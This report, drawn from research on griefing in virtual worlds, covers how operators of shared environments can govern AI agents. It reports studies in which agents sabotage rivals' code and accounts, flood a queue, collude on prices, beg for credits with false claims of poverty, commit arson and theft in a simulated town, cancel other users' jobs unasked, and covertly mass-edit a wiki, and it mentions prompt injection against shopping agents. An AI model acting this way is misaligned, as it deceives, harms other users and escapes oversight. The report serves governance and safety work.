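# Governing AI agents in shared environments: lessons from griefing in virtual worlds

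## What griefing is and where AI agents now share environments

Griefing is behaviour that spoils a shared online environment for the others in it. The word comes from multiplayer games, where players were using it by about 2000 for killing, robbing or pestering other players for fun. It now covers similar behaviour in any virtual world, meaning an online environment that many participants share and change, and that keeps running when any one of them leaves. The companies and volunteers who run virtual worlds have been trying to limit griefing since the early 1990s. More recently, programs built on AI models have begun to take part in forums, games, encyclopedias and markets, and the people who run those places face many of the same decisions.

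The first virtual worlds consisted of text. Richard Bartle and Roy Trubshaw are generally credited with the earliest, a "multi-user dungeon" or MUD, as the game designer Raph Koster notes in *Who Are These People Anyway?*. Griefers in these worlds could harass others using only words. Inverse's *How an online prank became the most hated type of in-game harassment* dates the oldest recorded case to 1993, in the text world LambdaMOO. Commercial games followed, including Ultima Online in 1997 and later EverQuest and World of Warcraft, which had 12 million monthly subscribers at its peak. These games added combat and property on a large scale, and their operators could lose paying customers to griefing. A 2011 article in the trade magazine Game Developer reports one producer's definition of a griefer as a customer who costs more money than he brings in. Building worlds such as Second Life, which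 opened in 2003, and Minecraft went further and let participants make the environment itself, which gave griefers the chance to wreck what others had built.

### Where griefing begins and ends

Griefing is an anti-social act that a player commits on purpose to disrupt another player's game, and enjoys because of the distress it causes. This definition comes from the summary of earlier academic literature in *Participant Observation of Griefing in a Journey Through World of Warcraft*, by Achterbosch, Miller and Vamplew.

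Defining griefing by its purpose is awkward because people can spoil others' experience in much the same way without meaning to. The Second Life Wiki mentions a resident who wore a scripted object that kept sending requests to animate other people's characters, and who had no idea it was doing so. Role-players in Ultima Online regarded a guild of elves as griefers because the game's fiction contained no elves, though Game Developer describes the elves as griefing only accidentally.

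Griefing differs from cheating, which means breaking a game's rules or tampering with its software to gain an advantage. A player who uses forbidden software to see through walls is cheating even if no opponent ever notices. A griefer need not break any rule. On an EverQuest server advertised as having no rules, a player called Fansy kept his character below level 6, where the game let nobody attack it, and led enormous monsters onto other players. These were some of the most hardened players in the game, and they complained until the server's operators made an exception to deal with him.

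*The Griefer Future* (Cascio, 2008) points out that simply beating another player in a contest is also not griefing. CCP, the company that runs the space game EVE Online, defines a fair contest broadly. A player named Cally founded a bank inside the game, took deposits, made loans at interest, and then kept all the money, which some estimates put at more than $100,000. CCP let the theft stand because it allows such schemes as long as players use only legitimate game mechanics. But it forbids griefing new players in the star systems where they work through the tutorial, according to a company clarification reported in *GM Post* (Askiras, 2014). Players may still target veterans anywhere, and newcomers who enter lawless space. Whether an attack counts as griefing can therefore depend on the star system where it happens.

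Thomas Malaby's essay *Ganking the Meaning Out of Games* (2007) proposes a test for drawing the line that doesn't rely on the operator's say-so. A game needs an uncertain outcome, and when a very powerful character kills a very weak one, with no history or objective between them, the outcome is certain, so the killer isn't playing the game. Malaby credits David Simkins with the obvious reply that the weak player's game is now to avoid being found. He answers that World of Warcraft gives weak players few places to go and slow ways of getting there, so they have little chance of hiding either. He is not fully convinced, since he has friends who enjoy this sort of danger. Still, the test is useful because it depends on what the target could have done, and Cally's depositors could have kept their money instead of depositing it.

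Harassment is aimed at a person and can continue outside the environment. Jackson asked ten World of Warcraft players about the worst behaviour they had met, and eight described something that happened outside the game itself, mostly on separate voice-chat services. One said that another player had screamed insults at him for ten minutes. CCP tolerates bank robbery within its game, but CCP Falcon (2018), in *Policy Update*, announced a public policy against real-life threats and harassment. The two categories overlap in practice. Blizzard, which runs World of Warcraft, also classes chat spam and hindering teammates as harassment, though it treats them as less severe than sexual harassment or publishing somebody's personal details.

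Participants disagree about nearly all of these borders, so common sense won't give an operator a single definition of griefing. Lin and Sun (2005), in *The ‘White-eyed’ Player Culture*, interviewed 53 people about two online games in Taiwan and read the games' discussion boards. When someone on a board called an act griefing, someone else almost always disagreed. Some interviewees who ran bots to raise their characters' rankings did not consider themselves griefers but accused others of griefing for doing the same. In an online survey by Achterbosch and colleagues, *Ganking, corpse camping and ninja looting* (2013), self-described griefers were more likely than others to call the disputed acts a part of the game that people had to accept.

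### The main forms

The plainest form of griefing is killing players who have no chance of winning, which gamers call ganking. Leigh Achterbosch spent some 490 hours covertly observing World of Warcraft through one character. At around level 60, the character had to cross a narrow approach to a portal to continue the game, and three or four far stronger players stood there killing whoever came. They killed him, waited beside his corpse, and killed him again when he revived ("corpse camping"). Some games also deduct experience points for each death. In Nick Yee's *Faces of Grief*, a player of one such game describes how a single stronger character can wipe out ten hours of progress.

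Griefers can block other players without fighting them. In Fortnite they can put up walls around a teammate, and in Second Life they have stopped traffic on roads, railways and waterways, often by overloading the server that runs the area. In worlds where players build things, griefers typically destroy what others have built. A Minecraft griefer who gets into somebody's server can demolish work that took hundreds or thousands of hours.

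Flooding a chat channel makes it useless to everyone else. Achterbosch and colleagues watched players fill World of Warcraft's trading channel with a running obscene joke while others tried in vain to advertise goods. Second Life griefers automated flooding with generators that swamp a whole region with messages and sounds, and with objects that copy themselves until they cover the land.

Scams range from Cally's bank to petty theft. In an Ultima Online story from 2000 that Inverse retells, a griefer held 1,600 units of his victims' wood, charged them 500 gold to return it, and then kept both the gold and the wood until they called in the game's staff. In a nastier Second Life scam, a resident picks up a free item and sets it down at home, where it starts to replicate or bombard the resident with messages.

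A griefer can also abuse the complaint system by reporting somebody who has broken no rule, so that moderators or an automatic filter punish that person. False reporting deserves more attention than its place at the end of most lists of griefing tactics suggests, because faster enforcement also makes it more effective.

Players are much more likely to call some behaviors griefing than others. In a survey of 1,028 players that Achterbosch and colleagues cite, 86.1% called chat spam griefing. Only 14.6% said the same of "mob camping", which means hogging the monsters that other players need to kill; 35.7% said it was not griefing, and the rest said it depended. Chat spam was also the most common form in that survey, with 20.9% meeting it several times a day. In Lin and Sun's interviews in Taiwan, however, flooding the public channels came up only once, while gratuitous swearing came up 13 times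 and cheating people out of equipment 12 times. There seems to be no standard mix of griefing that an operator can expect. The mix depends on what the environment lets people do and on who uses it.

### How common it is, and who suffers

Iain Coyne and colleagues published an often-cited survey of Second Life residents in 2009. Jackson reports that 95% of the 86 respondents had experienced some form of griefing. Coyne and colleagues counted 38% as frequent victims and 20% as perpetrators.

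These striking numbers come from a small sample. Second Life had more than 6.8 million registered residents in 2007. Even if the 86 respondents had been drawn from them at random, the 38% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and people with a story to tell are probably more likely to fill in a questionnaire about griefing. The share of perpetrators is even less certain. Jackson also cites an estimate from Foo and Koivisto's 2004 work that only around 3% of players grief. The gap may come partly from differences in the worlds and definitions used, and partly from what Lin and Sun call implicit griefers, who grief occasionally, hardly notice, and blame other age groups.

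*A taxonomy of griefer type by motivation* (Achterbosch, Miller and Vamplew, 2017) sorts griefers into eight types by motive, based on a survey of 1,188 players and 15 interviews. One type is the retaliator, who griefs in return for something done to them, so any count of griefers includes some who were victims first.

*Griefing in virtual worlds* (Chesney, Coyne and colleagues, 2009) examined who gets targeted in Second Life and how they respond. The researchers first observed the world in three periods over one week, according to a University of Nottingham release, *No escape from the bullies* (2007). They then rented land there and built an office. About 50 residents responded to their approach, and they held four focus groups. Residents told them that newcomers were the likely targets. One woman recalled that in her early days a group of four had thrown her around, fired guns at her and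 destroyed her first house.

The researchers concluded that power mattered in griefing as it does in school bullying, but that in Second Life power came from knowledge. An experienced resident knew how to push, cage or shoot a newcomer who did not yet know how to stop it. Residents proposed modest remedies: banding together to ban griefers from their own land, filing abuse reports, and treating their character as a shield between themselves and the insult. They also suggested that Linden Lab, the operator, could make Second Life less tolerant of griefers, but Linden Lab preferred residents to deal with the problem themselves. The study used focus groups of volunteers, so it cannot show how often any of this happens. Its explanation of why griefing affects the people least able to respond is plausible, though, and CCP's protected tutorial systems fit it well.

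### AI agents and the places they share

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or accounts. A simple chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent trying to sell a bicycle might write the advertisement, post it, haggle with buyers and choose when to lower the price.

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) judge an agent's autonomy by where decisions are made. A trading program that rigidly carries out its firm's strategy has little autonomy, however fast it trades, and a market full of such programs is really a society of firms. By contrast, an agent may take a broad goal from its user but choose the steps itself. The writer Howard Rheingold (2026) prefers the word "bot" because, in his view, "agent" implies agency.

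In this report, the operator is whoever runs the shared environment, such as the company behind a game or the volunteers who administer an encyclopedia. The deployer is the person or organisation that starts an agent and can change or stop it. If a shop's agent posts advertisements on a forum, the forum's owner is the operator and the shop is the deployer. Many writers on AI, including Lee and colleagues, use "operator" for the deployer, which causes much confusion.

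Some shared environments are nominally for agents only, but humans may still write or prompt the posts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit. Lee and colleagues note that Moltbook's public record does not show how much any post reflects an agent's own decisions rather than its user's prompting. 1F916, a newer forum for agents that Rheingold highlighted in August 2026, has no accounts or logins, and according to its front page, nothing stops a human from posting by hand.

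In other places, agents work among people. On Wikipedia, for example, an AI agent has edited articles alongside human volunteers. Griefing there still wastes people's time and undoes their work, as it always has.

In markets, booking systems and some games, agents compete for the same customers or resources. The best evidence so far comes from simulations. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which agents with competing profit goals divided a market between them without being told to collude, though these markets often had only two agents. They also imagine wealthy users' agents taking all the appointment slots. Competition between agents can cause harm that no participant reports, because colluding sellers have no reason to complain and their customers may not know. Some competitive environments are also agents-only, such as SpaceMolt, an online space game whose players are AI agents.

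Some old forms of griefing have close counterparts among AI agents. Lee and colleagues expect that agents in a large environment may learn to flood the communication channels to get in ahead of others. They also warn that a seller could hide an instruction in a product description to trick a shopping agent into buying, a trick similar to the free gift in Second Life.

An operator who opens an environment to agents therefore faces a series of decisions, and the earlier ones shape the later ones. The operator must first judge how far experience with human players applies to agents, then set the rules, and then decide whom to admit and who answers for each agent. The operator can make some harmful actions impossible by design, so they need no policing. The rest require some record of each participant's conduct, a way to receive and verify reports, and penalties and repairs for confirmed cases.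 Someone must have the authority to decide all this and hear appeals. Finally, the operator must test the arrangement before and after the agents arrive, because designers tend to tell themselves that players will never do a given thing, as Game Developer warned in 2011.

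## Which lessons about players apply to AI agents

An operator can check any measure borrowed from virtual worlds by identifying which feature of players made it work and whether AI agents share it. A week's suspension, for example, hurts a player who wants to play that week, and he will remember it the next time he is tempted to misbehave. He could return at once under a new account, but he would lose a character that took him months to build. An agent may have no wish to be there, no memory of the suspension and nothing invested in its account. In that case, suspension would be much less effective as a penalty, though it would still keep that account out for a week.

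Whether a lesson about players applies to an AI agent often depends on how the deployer set the agent up. For example, one agent may keep notes for weeks while another starts every session with no memory of earlier ones. The features to compare are motive, memory, how easily a participant can get a new identity, speed, variety, peer influence, and whether the participant acts on someone else's behalf.

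### Motive

Players who are more motivated by achievement also tend to be more interested in griefing. In the survey data behind *Faces of Grief*, Nick Yee found a correlation of 0.40 between the two motives among 1,995 players. Yee calls this high, but the motives share only about 16% of their variation, so many ambitious players have no interest in griefing. He attributes both motives to a desire for power and control, which achievers satisfy through better equipment and abilities, and griefers by dominating or tricking other people. That would explain why many griefers prefer an elaborate trick to a quick kill. One World of Warcraft player posed as a lovesick gnome in his underwear, followed a newcomer around declaring his love, and went through a dungeon with her before jeering at her in front of a crowd.

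When a griefer enjoys causing distress, the victim can spoil the fun by refusing to react. Refusing to react does not stop an agent that causes harm while pursuing a goal, because the agent gains nothing from anyone's distress. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov wrote in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) that no software agent yet set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. Such an agent is closer to Yee's achiever than to his griefer, and other participants matter to its goal mainly when they are in the way.

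Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Every model that Anthropic tried soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

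Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, lasting up to four hours, in which agents had conflicting instructions. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had locked the others out first. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled. Agents reached truces when they worked out that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. Many then apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. A griefer already knows that his victim wants him to stop, so there is no such misunderstanding to clear up. An operator who finds two agents wrecking each other's work should therefore find out what their deployers told them to do before deciding that either is malicious.

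### Memory, accounts and deployers

Deterrence prevents violations by making participants or deployers expect a penalty, so someone has to remember that penalties happen. Agents enter a market, as Anthropic puts it, with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them, although developers can give some agents long-term memory. An operator usually can't tell whether a given agent will remember, and penalties for agents without memory have to work without relying on the agent to remember them.

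Human griefers also use identity resets, escaping a penalty or a bad record by returning under a new account. Yee quotes a woman whose harasser kept making new characters to reach her after she blocked him. Players usually lose something by starting again, though. Another woman moved to a different server to escape a harasser and had to leave behind the first character she had made. But an agent's abilities come mostly from its underlying model, so it loses little by changing accounts, and its deployer can copy it at will.

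Several agents may also use the same account. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 used accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub that other agents had created. Banning such an account could block a copy that had done nothing wrong and leave the culprit free to continue elsewhere.

Agents are easier to govern than players in one respect, because a deployer can rewrite an agent's instructions, while nobody can change what a human griefer enjoys. The deployer can also remember earlier incidents, and can usually be identified and made to pay for harm. It makes sense to hold the firm responsible for everything done by the rigid trading programs that Lee and colleagues describe. A more autonomous agent may surprise its own deployer, but the deployer is still best placed to stop it happening again.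 None of this helps if the operator can't find the deployer, or if the deployer wanted the harm.

### Speed and identical mistakes

A moderator who reads complaints the next morning can keep up with a human griefer, who has to sleep, but agents can do damage for weeks without a break. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German wiki about programming, in May and June 2026. The agents appear to have coordinated with each other, and nobody detected them until late August. Volunteers on a busy wiki might well have noticed the edits, which averaged about 250 a day, so the lack of anyone watching probably mattered as much as the agents' speed.

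Agents can also work far too fast for any moderator to keep up. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get their jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly wrote background programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent was only trying to get its own work done, but together they made the queue nearly useless, as a chat spammer does to a trading channel. A complaint procedure would have been hopeless, but a cap on requests per participant would have helped regardless of what the agents wanted or remembered.

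The queue also jammed because so many agents had the same bad idea. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on building a game, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. People in the same position would have varied more. In most virtual worlds, an operator can treat ten matching complaints as fairly good evidence, because ten players are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Matching complaints from ten copies of one model are weaker evidence, because the copies may well make the same mistake even if none of them files a false report.

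Copies can also do harm by colluding. Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game, told each to maximise its own profit, and gave them a private channel. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. So an operator can't count on agents to keep each other in check just because their deployers compete.

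Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. Very few agents can also cause most of the harm. In the game SpaceMolt, for example, a single agent was behind every killing of another player. Banning may be enough when one agent is the problem, but if the fault lies in a model that dozens of deployers use, an operator who bans agents one at a time will have to keep banning new ones.

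### Emergence World

The fullest test of how agents behave when left together is a simulated town. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* reports on five separate copies of it, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. Every copy had the same roles, rules and starting resources, and only the underlying models differed. Four copies each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

The agents could walk between more than 40 places, talk, trade, publish blogs and vote on new laws. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by persuading the others that they had achieved something. The rules explicitly banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but agents always had tools for breaking some of these rules. An agent could pick a neighbour's pocket, or set fire to a building and put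 it out of use for four hours.

| World | Crimes recorded | What happened to the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683, still rising at the end | All survived |
| Mixed | 352 | Three survived |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | All died within those four days |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All survived |

Identical rules didn't produce identical conduct. The counts need careful reading, because they cover only punches, thefts and fires. The GPT-5 Mini agents look law-abiding, but they hardly did anything, including what they needed to do to stay alive. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the same experiment, also checked what agents said against their credit records. The Claude world, with no crimes, had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none and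 to be about to shut down, when it still had some. A lie told to five neighbours counted as five cases, so there were fewer than 18 separate incidents. An operator who watched only for forbidden actions would have missed all of these lies.

The Claude agents also cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals. All ten were copies of one model, so their agreement is weak evidence that a proposal is good.

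The mixed world is the most useful one for an operator who will admit agents from many deployers. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, compared with 352 on the company's page. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237. Violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions but only 0.6% of those of a third Gemini agent, Anchor. The three had different roles and histories, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee that agents with different experiences will behave alike.

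Two Claude agents lived in the mixed world, and one of them, Kade, broke the rules. After Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the same character committed none in the Claude-only world. Retaliation seems a simpler explanation than Emergence AI's, which is that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Kade acted only against the agent that had wronged it, and the other Claude agent, which had the same neighbours, neither threatened nor stole from anyone. An operator who removed Flora early would therefore probably have prevented Kade's thefts as well.

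The Grok agents changed in the opposite direction. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the restraining influence of calmer neighbours. That may be right, but the mixed world had only three Grok agents, filling three of the ten roles. Retaliation could also account for part of the difference. In the Grok world, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim hit back at once, and theft and threats followed within 90 minutes. When neighbours don't hit back, such a chain ends sooner and there are fewer violations, even if no agent's disposition has improved.

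Other evidence suggests that peers have some influence on agents. Anderson describes a real attack on another company in which OpenAI's agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. He adds that an agent would probably have found the others' messages only if it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged bad conduct more than they caused it. Operators of virtual worlds will recognise the problem, since people also behave worse around others who misbehave. How an agent behaves when tested alone is therefore only a rough guide to how it will behave among many others.

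The figures are weak evidence because they come from one representative run of each world. Emergence AI ran each set-up several times and says that the general pattern held while the figures varied. With ten agents to a world, one arsonist can change the total a great deal. Crime in the mixed world levelled off when seven of the agents had died, which makes the levelling-off less encouraging. The table is also a poor guide to which company's agents to admit today, because the researchers chose cheaper models to keep the cost down and newer ones have since replaced them.

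### Whether a simulated town invites role-play

The agents may have been acting out a story. Live Science raised this doubt in the headline of *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, which goes on to ask whether agents would do the same in the real world. Emergence World's wording gives the objection some support. Its instructions told agents that they could restore their influence if they "assert social dominance", and gave punching and intimidation as examples, before adding that physical violence was criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", and one agent's role was to manufacture conflict. A language model trained on many novels would probably treat such wording as a cue to play a part, at least sometimes.

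Every world contained the same hints, yet the Claude agents in their own world burned nothing. The hints alone therefore can't explain the differences, although the models may differ in how readily they play along. Anthropic's experiment with the three programming languages answers the objection better, because its agents sabotaged each other while doing an ordinary programming job with no character to play. Anthropic built the conflict into their instructions, so operators can't use the experiment to estimate how often such clashes will occur. But the company says it took the idea from behaviour it had seen in real use.

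How much the objection matters also depends on the environment. Games often contain villains, weapons and reasons for revenge. If agents burn buildings because the fiction suggests it, the operator of a game should expect arson, and other players lose their buildings whether or not the agent was playing a role. Emergence World is a much poorer guide to how agents would behave on a booking site or in an encyclopedia, where nothing suggests that they should play a destructive character.

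### One agent for everyone, or one each

Agents can also make things worse for each other when nobody is fighting and nothing in the setting suggests a drama. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared having a single agent act for several people who share something scarce with giving each person a separate agent. It tested both arrangements in 77 scenarios across four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge their code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placing a shared order or booking. Separate agents did worse in all four settings.

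The gap was widest for the computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, a single shared agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message each other and 7% for separate agents that couldn't. Some of the loss came from agents that did nothing. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

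Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. A player who deleted other people's work like this would soon be known as a griefer. Yet the episodes with such interference usually scored higher overall than those without it, so an operator who measures only total output could end up rewarding agents for harming individual users.

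In the shared orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as for only a side dish. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47–67% of cases. Agents also overrode each other. Depending on the model, 65–77% of group episodes included at least one edit that went against the request. Paliskara and colleagues don't establish that these edits caused the poor results, but the problems a moderator would find among these agents are mostly bad timing rather than griefing.

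The remedies that worked were quite specific. Blocking the checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 46% for rerunning them unchanged. Letting only a lead agent check out did no better than rerunning. At the clinic, the researchers only added instructions, which a deployer could do in an afternoon. They told every agent not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day appointment, to act on information relayed by someone else, and to finish booking before ending the call. Success with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that the single shared agent achieved without those instructions.

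The shared agent in these experiments saw every user's request. That may suit a clinic or a group of colleagues, but rival sellers would be foolish to accept it, so the experiments don't show that operators should make everyone share one agent. Where people keep separate agents, the operator can apply the idea behind the checkout block by requiring an agent to check what other users have asked for before it commits those users to anything.

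### What to borrow

The table applies the check to common measures from virtual worlds. Rollback means restoring a shared environment to its state before a harmful action.

| Measure | What it relies on | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a harmful action | Nothing about the participant | Carries over. Without the arson tool, no model could have burned the library. |
| Limiting how often anyone can act | Nothing about the participant | Carries over, and matters more because agents can send so many requests. |
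| Rollback | A record of what changed | Carries over, but must cope with thousands of changes. |
| General rules against spoiling things | Common sense and an idea of what others want | Needs changing. Specific procedures work better, and rules that depend on malice will miss much of the harm. |
| Suspensions and bans | Memory, and an account worth keeping | Needs changing. The penalty has to reach the deployer. |
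| Trusting several matching complaints | Independent judgement | Needs changing. Matching complaints from copies of one model may be one mistake. |
| Review by moderators afterwards | Griefers who act at human speed | Needs changing. Automatic limits have to contain the damage until a person can look. |
| Good example from other participants | Influence from peers | Needs changing. Agents seem to respond to their neighbours, but the evidence is too thin to rely on. |
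| Refusing to react | Pleasure in the victim's distress | Fails when an agent does harm in pursuit of a goal. |
| Shaming an account in public | A reputation that the participant cares about | Fails, unless the reputation belongs to the deployer. |

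## Writing rules that agents and their deployers can follow

A rule can forbid conduct based on the participant's intent ("do not upset people for fun"), the effect on others ("do not ruin other people's events"), or the type of action ("do not attack anyone inside a town"). For AI agents, an operator should mostly forbid types of action, choose them by the harm they tend to do, and consider intent when deciding the penalty. The three bases can give different answers, as a well-known incident in World of Warcraft shows.

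### The funeral raid

On 4 March 2006, players on World of Warcraft's Illidan server gathered beside a lake to mourn Fayejin, a fellow player who had died of a stroke that week. According to San Antonio Current's *When in PvP …*, her friends had announced the memorial on the game's message boards and hoped to record it for her parents. Opposing players led by two guilds, or clubs, charged out of the forest and killed all the mourners' characters (Gibbs, Carter and colleagues, 2013, *Serenity Now bombs a World of Warcraft funeral*). The mourners did not fight back, and the attackers later posted a video celebrating the raid.

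Illidan is a player-versus-player server, where the game's two factions may kill each other in contested areas, so the raiders did nothing wrong if judged by type of action. *Griefing, Massacres, Discrimination, and Art* (Humphreys and de Zwart, 2012) summarises the case for the raiders: the mourners could have met in a safe zone, and they expected strangers to suspend the rules without asking them first.

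A rule based on effect would condemn the funeral raid, because it hurt people who were really grieving. But players had often raided weddings and funerals held for game characters, and the killing looks the same on screen. This funeral was for a real person. The raiders evidently knew that, but an agent told to attack enemy players might not.

One raider's intent was unusually clear, because he boasted that he had gone out of his way to attack the mourners and loved seeing them cry. A rule against killing players to upset them would have covered him but not a guildmate who only wanted a fight, although both did the same thing to the same mourners.

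Gibbs and colleagues found that players were still arguing about the raid seven years later. Blizzard bases its policy on the type of action. Its staff do not intervene in player-versus-player disputes, even when somebody keeps killing a much weaker player, according to Blizzard's *Report PVP Harassment in World of Warcraft*. Players who dislike this can choose another kind of server or, in the modern game, switch player-versus-player combat off. The policy is hard on mourners, but everyone can know it in advance. An operator who wanted to protect memorials could let players reserve a place for an hour and forbid attacks inside it, so that nobody would have to guess how much the people there cared.

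### Why intent is a poor basis for agents

Few griefers admit in public that they meant harm, so others have to infer it. For *Ludic Ethics*, Sparrow, Gibbs and Arnold asked 20 players to judge four stories, including one about rivals who crash a wedding in a virtual world. One player said it was hard to know what a faceless stranger intended, so she looked at how much effort had gone into the act. Another thought the planning behind the wedding attack showed greater intent. This inference is reasonable for people, who seldom plan an attack without meaning harm. But an agent may plan a harmless delivery just as carefully, so an operator can learn very little about its intent from its planning.

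Agents also do harm while trying to be useful. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a system for running a knowledge base that agents contribute to, and warns that they can confidently state falsehoods, and even invent sources, without any hostile intent. The Anthropic agents that locked each other's accounts thought they were the ones under attack. An operator can ask an agent for its reasons but has no good way to check the answer. The deployer's instructions are better evidence, if the operator can get them.

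The drawback of leaving intent out of a rule is that the rule treats an accident like an attack. The operator has to correct for this when choosing the penalty. Johnson's system includes a separate procedure for agents that are only broken, though he did not test it in his simulation.

The other drawback is that some people do harm without breaking any written rule. David Myers, an academic who played City of Heroes as a character called Twixt, followed the game's rules strictly but ignored the players' customs. Humphreys and de Zwart describe how he teleported opponents into computer-controlled characters, a tactic the players had agreed not to use. Other players sent him death threats. An agent that knows only the written rules will behave like Twixt without meaning to provoke anyone, so the operator has to write down any custom that matters.

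A warning can partly replace proof of intent. If the operator tells a deployer to stop harmful behaviour that the rules don't list, continuing it becomes a violation whatever the reason. The operator then has to prove only that the deployer received the warning and that the behaviour continued.

### How much conflict to allow

The operator of EVE Online, where Cally kept his depositors' money for himself, goes unusually far in permitting betrayal. Kotaku quotes a note in which the support team tells scam victims it can do nothing for them. Most game companies forbid scams, and many employ staff to restore stolen goods.

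CCP's tolerance may even have been good for business. *Currin Trading*, written by a player who ran a Ponzi scheme in EVE that promised 20% interest after two weeks, says that a magazine article about a huge theft in 2005 drew in tens of thousands of new players. He is proud of his swindle and a poor source for that figure, but the article does seem to have drawn him to the game.

Even CCP Games prohibits some scams. Its *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events* forbids scammers from using charities as a front, whether inside or outside the game. The player-written wiki EVE University also lists impersonation, fraud in character sales, and tricking people out of real-life assets as prohibited.

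CCP also banned one version of a scam in which the swindler promises to double whatever money the victim sends. According to CCP Games' *Notice concerning scams citing the wallet API*, some scammers linked to faked transaction records, so victims thought a software bug had lost their payment and complained to customer support. CCP banned this version because it would no longer tolerate the confusion.

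Several of these exceptions protect things outside the game's fiction, such as real money and the time of CCP's staff. Allowing betrayal seems defensible when participants have agreed to risk it and their losses stay inside the game. A market where agents spend their users' real money doesn't meet those conditions, so EVE's example doesn't justify allowing scams there. But in a space game played only by agents, theft may be a large part of what the deployers enjoy.

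An operator who wants both kinds of environment can separate them. Sparrow and colleagues recommend separate spaces for different kinds of play, with a clear minimum standard that applies in all of them. With agents, the deployer should be the one who opts in to the lawless space, because an agent that enters it by accident has not consented on its user's behalf.

### The ban on automated play

Game operators have for decades written rules about software that plays on a person's behalf, and these rules are the closest precedent for rules about AI agents. Koster's *A brief history of botting* explains that administrators of text worlds objected to automation because they had tuned their games for players of a certain efficiency, and automated players ran out of content too fast. LegendMUD allowed automatic hunting but placed death traps on the usual routes, including rooms that took all of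 a character's equipment.

CCP Games bans automation outright. Its *Team Security* (2022) quotes the licence agreement, which prohibits software and stored patterns of play that gain items or status "at an accelerated rate when compared with ordinary Game play". In the forum discussion of *Team Security*, a member of CCP's security staff told players that an automated ship breaks the rule even if it only docks and undocks, and compared a bot to a chess program that wins in half a minute where a person needs two minutes. A player joked in reply that a person giving no input at all would take forever, so every bot is faster. The joke is a fair criticism, because the clause is about speed, while the staff enforce a ban on automation at any speed.

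A speed test cannot catch an AI agent that uses the ordinary controls and pauses between clicks as a person would. Such an agent may earn no more per hour than a human player, though it can play all night. CCP Games relies on internal logs, which it says reveal macros even when players try to hide them. But it was describing bots that, according to its staff, had clear goals and simple methods. An agent that varies its route and answers messages would probably be harder to spot.

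CCP already bans some human players by mistake. Certain ships can fight almost unattended using drones, which is legal but also common among bots. A staff member acknowledged in the *Team Security* discussion that this sometimes leads to wrongful bans, which CCP lifts when a player's complaint proves right. A stricter test meant to catch agents that play like people would presumably lead to more wrongful bans.

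An operator who wants only humans should therefore forbid software from choosing or carrying out actions, regardless of speed, and accept that logs alone won't find every case. An operator who admits agents doesn't need to use speed to distinguish them from people. If the operator is worried that tireless participants will mine all the ore, it can limit how much each person or deployer may mine per day.

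Another of CCP's rules is a better model. Many EVE players control several characters at once, and Engadget's *CCP to target EVE Online botters in 2015* (2014) reported that this remained legal. But from January 2015, CCP banned sending one command to several characters at once if it had consequences in the game's universe. The rule, as reprinted by EVE News 24 (2014), forbade using such commands to fly ships, move goods or interact with other characters, for example, but allowed players to use them to arrange windows and change settings. A deployer could quickly turn such a list into an agent's permissions.

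CCP Games' *Overlays, ISK Buyer Amnesty and Account Security* (2016) would give a deployer little guidance, because it disapproves of any outside software that gives an "unfair benefit" but lets CCP choose to tolerate some of it.

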